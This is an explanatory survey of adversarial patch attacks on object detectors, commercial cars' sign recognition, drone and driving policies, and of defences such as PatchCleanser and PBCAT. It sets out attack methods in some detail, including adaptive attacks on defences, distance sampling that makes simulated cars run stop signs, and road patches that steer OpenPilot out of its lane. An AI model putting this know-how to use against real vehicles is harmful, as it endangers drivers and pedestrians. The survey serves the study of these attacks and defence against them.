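| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

These figures come from a version of the test with 11 sign types, grouped by shape and size. With 100 types, the small patch raised the share of missed or mislabelled signs by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Lighting had the largest effect, and leaving out the software's lighting step raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

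Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than researchers had believed. Their table supports this for small patches but much less for large ones, which they describe as close in size to those in earlier stop-sign attacks. Some of the large patches' effect may come from covering the sign, because they compared each patched sign with a bare one, and a patch of nearly three square feet hides much of a sign whatever its pattern. They also didn't print the patches for the main test, so it leaves out errors in ink and colour.

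*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests 23 published attacks on 48 detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, where the weather and camera position can be changed, unlike in a photograph. Every attack appears in the same scenes, with the same sun, weather and camera angles, which is nearly impossible to arrange outdoors. Each scene is also rendered with unaltered objects and with random noise on the objects. To calculate an attack's success rate, the paper divides the detector's score under attack by its score on the clean scene and subtracts the result from one. If recall, the share of objects found, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the success rate is 50%. But if random noise alone lowers recall to 0.6, half of that drop did not require a computed pattern.

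### On the roof or around the car

The patch that works best in software may not be the best one once printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compared a patch on a car's roof with three long strips laid on the ground around the car. It used one detector, YOLOv3, with full access to the model.

In software, the strips reduced the detector's objectness scores by 85.5% on average and the roof patch by 72.6%. Random patterns in the same places reduced them by 20.7% and 29.1%, respectively. After printing, the roof patch worked better than the strips. For parked cars in the sun, filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patch lowered the average score to 25% and 29% of its original value, and the strips lowered it to 43% and 75%. This is probably because the roof patch stays in the same place on the car, whereas small errors in laying out the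 strips change how they line up with the car.

However, the reversal depends partly on the measure. By mAP, which the attacker wants to lower, the roof patch was already slightly ahead in software, at 6.0 against 7.5 for the strips. The study's table of printed results also cites Du and colleagues' 2022 experiment, so those measurements may not be new. An average score also does not show how often the detector missed the car. If the car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports it, but one with a threshold of 0.25 still does.

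### Traffic signs and four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested both obstacles together on commercially available cars. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States, past printed signs on the empty roof of a car park. They tried three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, chosen because each had transferred to an unfamiliar model in physical tests. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two substitute detectors.

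Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one car did both). That made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and substitute detector, with three runs each. The car displayed the sign correctly in every run of 28 combinations and missed it in every run of the other two. Both successful attacks involved the stop sign on the same car, one with Eykholt's RP2 method and the other with a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues. Each worked when computed on one substitute detector but failed with the other.

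The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Those tests were also a poor guide to which method would work. RP2 had transferred in only 18.9% of cases. The third method had transferred in 89.8% and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, but it failed in all of Wang's tests.

Wang's team suspected that the cars stored the signs they detected. To check, they held a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the missing sign every time. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the software could record the sign, while a patch meant to create a false sign has to work only once.

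If the software has m chances to record a sign, and the attack works with probability x at each, the team's formulas reduce to

hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ
planting succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The system has m = d/(v × t) chances to record a sign, where d is the distance over which it can detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to record a sign. At 15 metres per second, with a range of 30 metres and half a second to record, there are four chances. An attack that works half the time then hides a real sign in 6% of approaches, because it must work all four times, but plants a false one in 94%, because it needs to work only once.

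The team applied the full formulas, which allow x to vary with distance, to their own measurements of printed attacks. RP2 hid the stop sign from the detector it was made for in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames taken between 5 and 10 metres away. The team estimated that RP2 would succeed 6.6% of the time against a system with memory. For Zhao's methods, the corresponding estimates on detectors they were not made for were 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making a false one appear.

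These estimates rest on the strong assumption that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. Suppose a patch always works in sunshine and never under cloud, and half the days are sunny. Its true success rate is 50%, with or without memory. The cars' all-or-nothing results suggest that successive moments were closely linked.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation either, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The slow driving may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. At the car park's limit of 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 at 30 miles an hour, so the software had far longer to record each sign. Wang's team did not try to make the cars detect signs that weren't there. They recorded what the dashboard displayed, so their results don't show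 how a car that steers or brakes by itself would behave.

### A low average and a single success

A sceptic can point out that success rates have fallen almost every time a test became more realistic. ImageNet-Patch's targeted attack lost most of its effect on unfamiliar networks, and small patches lost about half of theirs on real signs. These losses came from separate tests, and an attack on a product would face both. On the cars, 28 of 30 attempts had no effect, even in good light and with methods chosen because they had transferred well before. On this view, a reported 90% success rate against a known model on a computer is almost no guide to the danger on a road.

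An attacker can buy the product, try every published pattern on it, and keep the one that works, rather than rely on an average patch. This makes Wang's result alarming. In all three runs, patches fooled one of the two cars that recognised stop signs, even though the methods were several years old and not adapted to that car. A maker may install the same software in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, so one working pattern could work on all of them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Attack methods also keep improving, and systems that store detected signs in memory are easier to fool with false signs. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Bill Swearingen drove a patterned car past a roadside surveillance camera in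 August 2026 and declared the pattern effective, but the article mentions no independent check.

A patch taken from a paper would probably fail on a car chosen at random. But a manufacturer needs to know whether any patch works on its own product, and a low average success rate across other companies' cars doesn't show that. Wang's team estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car sold by five brands after testing one model from each of four.

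### What a sound test reports

A sound test starts by comparing the adversarial patch with two controls, the unaltered object and a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place, all filmed under the same conditions. One plain patch may not be enough, because in Zhu's tests a white patch lowered SSD's mAP about four points more than random noise did.

It also reports the number of separate trials. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds in all three, the rate could be as low as 37%. Thirty failures in a row would lower the upper limit to about 10%. Wang's team could not do that many runs, because three runs of every sign already took more than two hours per car and the light would have changed. The frames of a single drive can't be counted as separate trials, because they share the same print,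 light and road.

A study should report results by distance, angle and speed, because an average can hide the one stretch of road where the software reads the sign correctly. It should test some models that the attacker did not use to compute the patch or to choose between candidates, preferably models with a different design and different training data. It should also state what counted as success, such as a missed sign at a given confidence threshold or a dashboard that never displayed the sign.

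## Defences against patches and what they can guarantee

Researchers designed many early defences for faint changes to the whole image. Some clean the image by removing noise or rescaling it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that such cleaning works less well against patches, because an attacker can change a patch's pixels without restriction. A patch made for the street also has coarse shapes that already survive printing and being photographed from a distance. Other defences train a network to withstand only faint changes, but the changes inside a patch can be far larger.

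Training against faint changes sometimes also helps against patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *PBCAT* by attacking detectors with the patch that Thys's team designed to hide people. The training raised the average precision for people from 37.3 to 56.1 on Faster R-CNN, but lowered it from 53.9 to 29.9 on another detector, FCOS.

Defences designed against patches either find and remove the patch, train the network on patched images, or prove that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer.

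### Finding and removing the patch

Early patches contained many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), which Naseer, Khan and Porikli published in 2019, looks for the regions where these changes are strongest and smooths those regions before the image reaches the network.

An attacker who knows that a defence looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels can make the patch smoother. If the defence marks any step of more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the row 0, 1, 0, 1 contains three such steps. The row 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 contains none, although it also runs from black to white. Attackers often smooth their patches anyway so that they work at a distance.

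An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. When Li and colleagues used an adaptive attack against Faster R-CNN, its AP was 24.1 with LGS and 37.3 with no defence.

LGS looks much better when the attacker ignores it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences that find and remove patches, using 94 patches from 13 attack methods. They pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures, making 94,000 images, and ran 11 detectors. The attackers had full access to the detector but did not allow for the defence. The table gives the AP for people with six of the nine defences. Its last column shows the lowest score in the study's main comparison, which did not include every attack. The scores without patches come from the paper's supplement.

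| Defence | No patch | Patches, average | Patches, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not reported |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |

NutNet is a network trained to reconstruct only ordinary pictures, so a region it reconstructs badly is probably a patch. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in meaning and texture, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car. NAPGuard and SAC are networks trained to locate patches.

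Defences that learn from examples depend heavily on those examples. With SAC, AP against AdvCloak, a clothing pattern outside the main comparison, was only 4.2. It rose to 71.3 after SAC was retrained on part of the team's collection that excluded AdvCloak. The same retraining raised AP with another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.3 to 22.4. Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were also hard to remove. NutNet raised AP from 33.9 to 72.3 against Thys's patch, but only from 73.5 to 80.5 against a dog-like patch, which did less damage to begin with.

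Zheng and colleagues also filmed 30 of the patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. PAD, one of the best defences in the software tests, did worse than many of the others on this footage because it tended to mistake people for patches.

They then adapted the attacks to the defences. Where they could compute gradients through a defence, they added its output to the attacker's loss to train the patch to fool both the detector and the defence. This easily defeated SAC, while PAD held up well. But PAD relies on a large segmentation model that the team could not compute gradients through, so they could only train the patch to resemble its surroundings, which may be a weaker attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about such cases in their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

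### Training on patched images

Adversarial training adds attacks to the network's training data. For patches, the problem is

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ ⊙ M; θ), y ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer, and M is the mask that confines the change δ to a patch. The inner step searches for the patch that causes the largest loss L, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two steps.

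Sukrut Rao and colleagues used this method on classifiers in 2020, searching for the position where each patch did the most harm. The search requires running the network many times, and a detector's training pictures often contain several objects, each of which needs its own patch. Li and colleagues therefore judged that the early methods needed too much computation for detectors.

The training method PBCAT places a square at random within an object's bounding box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It keeps the 32 with the steepest gradients, where a change should affect the loss most. It also changes pixels across the whole image by up to 4/255. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights also computes them for the pixels, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

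The next table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) in detecting people, with attacks adapted to each defence. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothing. Their results come from tests on computer-generated figures, while the patch results come from tests on photographs.

| Defence | No patch | Thys's patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
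| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Jedi removes regions whose pixels are hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues argue that Jedi is hard to evade because making a patch more predictable also weakens it. The table supports this claim for patches but not for clothing.

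A detector trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 against Thys's patch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the faint whole-image change raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the small squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the faint change prevents the network from learning to resist only the kind of patch used in training. Beyond a certain size, larger training patches hid too much of the object and made the detector less robust.

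PBCAT's benefit varied with the detector. On DN-DETR, a newer design, it raised the AP against AdvTexture only from 0.3 to 16.8. Most of the tests were digital, but the team also ran the Faster R-CNN version on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it detected them in most frames.

A defence that survives one team's adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. SAC, for example, gave some protection against Li's adaptive attack but collapsed under Zheng's.

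### Certified robustness

A certified defence replaces the search for the best attack with a proof. Let D be a classifier together with its defence, and x a clean image with the correct label y. The defence is certifiably robust on x if

D( (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p ) = y for every allowed mask M and every pattern p

The allowed masks might be every square that covers 2% of the image, in any position. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which the proof succeeds. If it is 60%, no attacker who stays within the allowed masks can push accuracy on that test set below 60%, even with full knowledge of the defence.

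*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence that works with any image classifier. It hides parts of the picture behind blank squares, called masks, which have to be large enough for at least one of them to cover the whole patch, wherever it is.

In one dimension, if the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the last, the masks must be at least

m = p + s − 1

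pixels wide. For a row of six pixels, a patch of two and a step of two, m is 3. Masks over pixels 1–3 and 3–5, plus a last one over 4–6 to reach the edge, cover every possible patch. For a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 image, six positions in each direction require a step of 33 pixels, so each of the 36 masks measures 64 by 64. Each hides about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch.

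### Double masking step by step

PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask to the image in turn and records the classifier's label.
2. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, leaves that mask in place, and adds every second mask in turn. If the label stays the same every time, it returns that label. If not, it rejects it.
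4. If it has rejected every dissenting label, it returns the most common one.

Suppose a patch makes a network label a dog "cat". Of the 36 masked copies, the network labels 34 "cat", one "fox", and one, whose mask covers the patch, "dog". The patch is still visible in the "fox" copy, so the label changes to "dog" when a second mask covers it, and the program rejects "fox". In the "dog" copy, the patch is already covered, so the label stays "dog" wherever the program adds a second mask. The program therefore returns "dog", even though the network labelled 34 of the 36 copies "cat".

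The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so this includes each mask on its own. Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let C be a mask that covers it. With C applied, the patched image and the clean image are identical.

The first round therefore includes at least one correct label, the one under C. If all the labels agree, they must all be correct.

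If they disagree, suppose the dissenting label under some mask A is wrong. The second round includes the pair A and C, which hides the patch, so by the condition this pair gives the correct label. The second-round labels under A therefore disagree, and the program rejects the wrong label. The same is true of every wrong dissenting label, so step 3 can never return one.

If the most common label is correct, every dissenting label is wrong, so the program rejects them all and step 4 returns the correct answer. If the most common label is wrong, the correct label under C is one of the dissenting labels. With C in place the image is clean, so adding any second mask still gives the correct label, and step 3 returns it. The program therefore returns the correct label in every case.

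The argument assumes nothing about the classifier's training, so it also covers a planted trigger, provided that the trigger fits under one mask.

To certify an image, the program has to check all 36 single masks and all 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, which takes 666 runs of the classifier. Answering usually takes fewer runs, because on a clean image the classifier tends to give the same label under all 36 single masks, and the program can stop there. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 62.2% for the full version on the same pictures.

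### Certified accuracy since 2021

On the full ImageNet test, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, against 84.8% for the same network without a defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. Earlier defences relied on networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture. This limits how many features a patch can corrupt, but makes the network less accurate.

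Progress since then is harder to judge. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels per picture, still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for a single label. *PatchCURE* (2023) made the method faster by masking the values in a middle layer of the network as well as, or instead of, the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of PatchCURE against patches of the same size and reported 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy.

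*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy, 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% clean accuracy. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover the patch wherever it is, and the classifier labels each masked image. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

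This rule seems exploitable. Suppose the classifier labels the image "dog" under each of the six masks that cover the patch. The attacker can influence the label under every other mask. If the patch makes the classifier return "dog" under one of those masks, "cat" under six and "bird" under the rest, then "dog" appears seven times and "cat" exactly six, so the program returns "cat". An attacker may not be able to control the labels that precisely, but a certificate has to rule out this possibility.

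One round of masking is enough for the weaker guarantee that the system will detect a patch. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, an earlier defence of this kind, Minority Reports, reached 74.3%, close to CertMask's figure. But a system that only detects patches has to withhold its answer when it finds one, so an attacker can still stop it from working. CertMask's single round may still require a lot of computation. For a 2% patch, its formula gives 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 single and double maskings.

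### A certificate for an image already under attack

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set of clean, labelled pictures. A car's computer receives unlabelled pictures, any of which may contain a patch. It could check whether the classifier predicts the same label under every pair of masks as it does for the whole picture, and treat agreement as a certificate.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this check always fails in the case that matters most, when a patch has changed the label of a picture that would have passed without it. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the labels disagree and the program cannot issue a certificate, even though PatchCleanser would still return the right answer.

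Their method, MRCert, tests combinations of up to four masks to determine whether the picture contains a patch and whether another patch could change its answer. The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-by-16 patches. MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the pictures whose label the attack had changed, and for 24.8% when the patches were 32-by-32. PatchCURE scored zero in both tests, as the argument implies. The trade-off is that MRCert had lower certified accuracy than PatchCURE on clean pictures, at 39.5% for the larger patch.

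### The limits of the proof

A defender using PatchCleanser has to choose the mask size in advance. If the patch is larger than expected, the masks may all fail to cover it, and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the patch size is safe but makes the masks larger, so fewer images pass the test. With 36 masks, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a 64-by-64 patch and 20.5% for a 112-by-112 patch, which covers a quarter of the picture.

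The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape. In a test on 500 images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangular patch of that area. Certifying against rectangles required masks of six shapes, because a long, thin patch can stick out from under a square mask.

Two patches are even harder to defend against, because the defender needs two masks at once to remove both. The proof then requires the classifier to label the image correctly under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 66,711 such combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches each covering 1% of the image, and 63.2% for one patch covering 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any 224-by-224 images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

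The proof also depends on how well the classifier recognises images with missing pixels. A dog is often recognisable with its legs hidden, but a speed limit may not be readable without one of its digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% of German traffic sign images with one network and 4.8% with another. Against real patches, it even did slightly worse than no defence, because the networks misclassified the masked signs.

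Training the networks to cope with masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The study trained each network once and used 2,000 test images. Its patches were all digital, but the certificate covers any change within the stated area, including a printed patch, as long as the rest of the picture stays the same.

Guarantees for detectors are harder to get, because masking can change a detector's correct output. A mask over one corner of a photograph may leave the label "street" unchanged, but it can hide a pedestrian completely. The detector's outputs on differently masked copies of the image then disagree even when there is no patch. A policy that returns a steering angle has a similar problem, since small differences between its outputs are normal.

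Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against one patch per scene. With YOLOv3, the AP for people was 32.2 without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87.4. These scores measure performance against one particular attack, so they do not show how many people either certified defence is guaranteed to detect. ObjectSeeker must also account for every possible patch location, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

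## Patches against systems that act on what they see

Most of the tests described so far ended with a wrong label or a missing bounding box. In a car or a drone, the network's output guides movement, which changes what the camera records next. Small errors can add up over many frames, but the system also gets many chances to recover.

### What the system observes and what is there

In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the usual model of such a system. At each step the world is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the cars at a junction. The system receives an observation, for example a camera image, which reveals only part of the state. Its policy selects an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The system also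 receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward, called the return, as large as possible on average:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −100 for a crash five steps away counts as −59 now.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this model. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker makes the system observe a different state, ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The policy π picks its action a for the false state, but the world moves on from the true one:

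a is drawn from π(a | ν(s)), and the next state s′ from p(s′ | s, a)

If an attacker makes a car's satellite receiver place it two metres to the left of its real position, the car plans a route from the wrong place and may hit a wall. The attack changes the position reading but not the car's surroundings or its policy, whereas a poisoning attack alters the policy during training.

Zhang and colleagues showed how to compute the most harmful attacker for a fixed policy. This attacker minimises the whole return, not just the next reward, so it may allow a harmless action now if that leads to a worse position later. Finding a good policy against this attacker is harder. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker chooses what it observes, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because its actions do not depend on its observations.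 They also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state under attack.

They did find a limit on the damage. The return falls by at most α times the largest change that a false observation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, where

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward

This limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no two returns can differ by more than 200. The formula is therefore informative only if false observations change the action probabilities by about 1% or less. In practice, the formula led to a training method that penalises a policy for acting differently on neighbouring observations. The method made policies considerably more robust in video games and simulated robot tasks.

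A patch on a stop sign fits the model well, because it changes what the car sees but the car still has to stop. But an attacker with a printed patch is weaker than the attacker in the model, who can choose the most damaging false observation separately for every state. The set of observations the model permits in a state, B(s), usually contains only those close to the true one, so training on that set offers no assurance against a patch.

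### A fresh change for every frame, or one that stays

The first attacks on policies adapted to each frame. Huang and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient-sign method to the images that game-playing networks received. Lin and colleagues then attacked only when the network strongly preferred one action. In a tennis-like game such as Pong, a wrong move matters most just before the ball arrives. Lin and colleagues also planned sequences of changes that led the network to a state the attacker had chosen.

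Such an attacker has to intercept each image, compute a change and insert it before the policy acts. At 60 frames per second, the attacker has about 17 milliseconds to do this. Many game-playing networks also take the last few frames together as input, and some of those frames are already in memory by the time the attacker has computed a change.

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed one pattern in advance. They recorded a single game, kept the moments when the choice of action mattered most, and searched for one faint change that would alter the action in as many of those moments as possible. They tested patterns made this way on three Atari games, with networks trained by three different methods. Some patterns eliminated the entire return, even when no pixel value changed by more than 0.01. Adding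 the pattern took about 0.03 milliseconds per frame, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an earlier method.

An attack on a policy can therefore use the same pattern on every frame. These patterns still covered the whole image, however, and somebody had to add them inside the system. An attacker can put up a patch without that access and leave, and it stays in view for as long as the camera points at it. But the attacker gives up control over timing, and the same pattern has to work as the distance, angle and light change. The best fixed pattern can never beat the best changing one, because an attacker who could choose a new pattern for every frame could also keep using the same one.

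### From a misread frame to an accident

To get from a fooled network to an accident, four things have to be true:

1. The patch makes the network misread a frame.
2. The network misreads enough frames, at the distances that matter.
3. Tracking software, other sensors and any human driver fail to correct the error.
4. The controller responds to the error with a harmful action.

A per-frame success rate directly supports only the first of these. Whether enough frames fail depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose a tracker, the software that links detections of one object from frame to frame, drops an object after 10 missed frames in a row, and a patch makes the detector miss the object in 90% of frames. If the frames fail independently, the chance that any given 10 frames in a row all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they fail together, as when the patch works throughout the approach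 on nine days out of ten and never on the tenth, the chance is 90%.

The length of the approach matters too. Over 30 frames, a run of ten misses can start at any of 21 places, so the chance of one rises to 87% if the frames fail independently, almost as high as if they fail together. But for a weaker patch with a 60% miss rate, the chance over 30 frames is only 5% if they fail independently, compared with 60% if they fail together, as they seemed to with the commercial cars.

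A wrong output may also be harmless. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) make this point about an earlier attack on a network that steers drones. That attack pushed the steering angle as far as possible from the correct one, so the attacker could not choose where the drone went and might even have made it fly better.

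### Do altered stop signs make a car run them?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stop-sign attacks on the whole driving system, from detection to vehicle control. They tested five combinations of three published attacks, including Eykholt's RP2, and four detectors. They printed the signs, stood them at the roadside, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured the detection rate over each stretch of about five metres. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and a speed controller, and deleted simulated detections of the sign to match the measured rates.

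Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, in ten runs for each speed and combination, because the misses came at distances where they did not affect braking. At 30 miles an hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop. The detector YOLOv3 missed one altered sign in 53% of frames overall but detected it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

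The highest miss rate, 71% for RP2 on YOLOv2, is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because YOLOv2 missed an ordinary stop sign 66% of the time, averaged over the same stretches of road. It could not detect the ordinary sign from more than about 20 metres.

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to how attackers choose distances during optimisation. Earlier methods sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range. But the sign's size is inversely proportional to its distance, so when a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². The sign doubles in size as the car goes from 40 metres away to 20, and doubles again between 20 metres and 10. Uniform sampling gives the second doubling twice the weight of the first, although it lasts half as long.

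The team therefore sampled sizes in proportion to 1/s². They also excluded distances at which the car can no longer stop in time and those at which the detector would miss an ordinary sign anyway. With both changes, the simulated car did run stop signs, and the table shows how often. The gaps in the table are combinations the team left out because the car did not always stop at an unaltered sign.

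| Speed | RP2, YOLOv2 | FTE, YOLOv3 | FTE, YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 mph | – | 100% | 80% |
| 35 mph | – | – | 100% |

FTE is a newer attack than RP2, and the 10% figure required an additional smoothness penalty. The original versions scored zero in all six cases. Sampling by 1/s² raised the average violation rate to 20% and limiting the range raised it to 28%, so neither change was enough by itself.

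The zero results in the first test also depended on the car's braking and sign tracking. When the team varied the braking strength and used trackers that dropped a sign after 5, 6 or 40 missed frames, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned attack in 98%.

The zeros also warrant caution because the simulator deleted detections at random within each stretch of road. This treats frames as independent, which makes long runs of misses rare when the miss rate is moderate. If real misses come in clusters, the original attacks may have been more dangerous than they appeared in the simulation. On the other hand, the simulated car had no map and no long-term memory for signs, either of which could make a car stop despite the misses.

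The same study tested Xu's adversarial T-shirt on a simulated pedestrian. The original design led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. The comparison does not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the detectors' short range may have caused some of these collisions.

### Bending the lane

Attacking a system that keeps a car in its lane poses a different problem, because a single frame has little effect on the car's path. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can be installed in many ordinary cars. It finds the lane lines with a neural network, plots a path between them and steers along it. To keep the ride smooth, it limits steering changes to 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if one frame caused the system to request a 90-degree turn, a car travelling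 at 45 miles an hour would move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived.

To leave its lane, a car has to drift 0.285 metres on a typical local road or 0.735 metres on a highway. At 0.3 millimetres per frame, the shorter drift would take 950 frames, or 48 seconds. But the errors compound, because each frame turns the wheels further and the car is already pointing the wrong way. If the steering moves at its limit in every frame, a rough calculation at constant speed gives

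drift after N frames = 0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + N²)

The car drifts 12 centimetres sideways after 10 frames, 30 after 14, and 74 after 19. At 20 frames per second, it leaves a highway lane in just under a second.

The attacker therefore has to fool nearly every frame for about a second, and the later frames depend on how far the earlier ones have already moved the car. Driving a real car through every step of the optimisation would be impractical. Sato and colleagues instead recorded one ordinary drive along the road and computed what the camera would have seen from the altered path:

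1. They converted each frame to a view from above and pasted in the current patch.
2. They ran the system on the frame to get a steering angle.
3. A simple model of the car's motion turned that angle into a new position and heading.
4. They shifted and rotated the next frame to match, converted it back to the driver's view, and repeated the process.

The researchers could not compute gradients through the steering software, so they instead optimised the patch to bend the planned path by increasing the path's slope at every point. The patch resembled a dirty road repair. It contained only shades of grey, stayed darker than the lane markings and left them in place. It was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

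The team used 40 recorded drives to create 80 scenarios, one attack to the left and one to the right for each drive, and computed a patch for each scenario. At least 97.5% of the attacks pushed the simulated path out of the lane, in 0.9 seconds on average, while a driver typically takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. Drivers could still intervene earlier if the patch looked suspicious, so the team asked 100 people whether they would. Fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch took effect, even with the most visible version.

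These paths came from altered recordings, and the attack used a separate patch for each place and full knowledge of the system. In a driving simulator, the attack made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. A real car with automatic emergency braking also hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, but the team injected the attack's traces into the car instead of laying a patch on the road. The test is good evidence that the braking system would not have corrected the error, but it does not show that a printed patch would have caused it.

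Sato and colleagues credit the Chinese company Tencent with an earlier demonstration on a product. Its researchers used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a nonexistent lane on a road that had no lane lines of its own.

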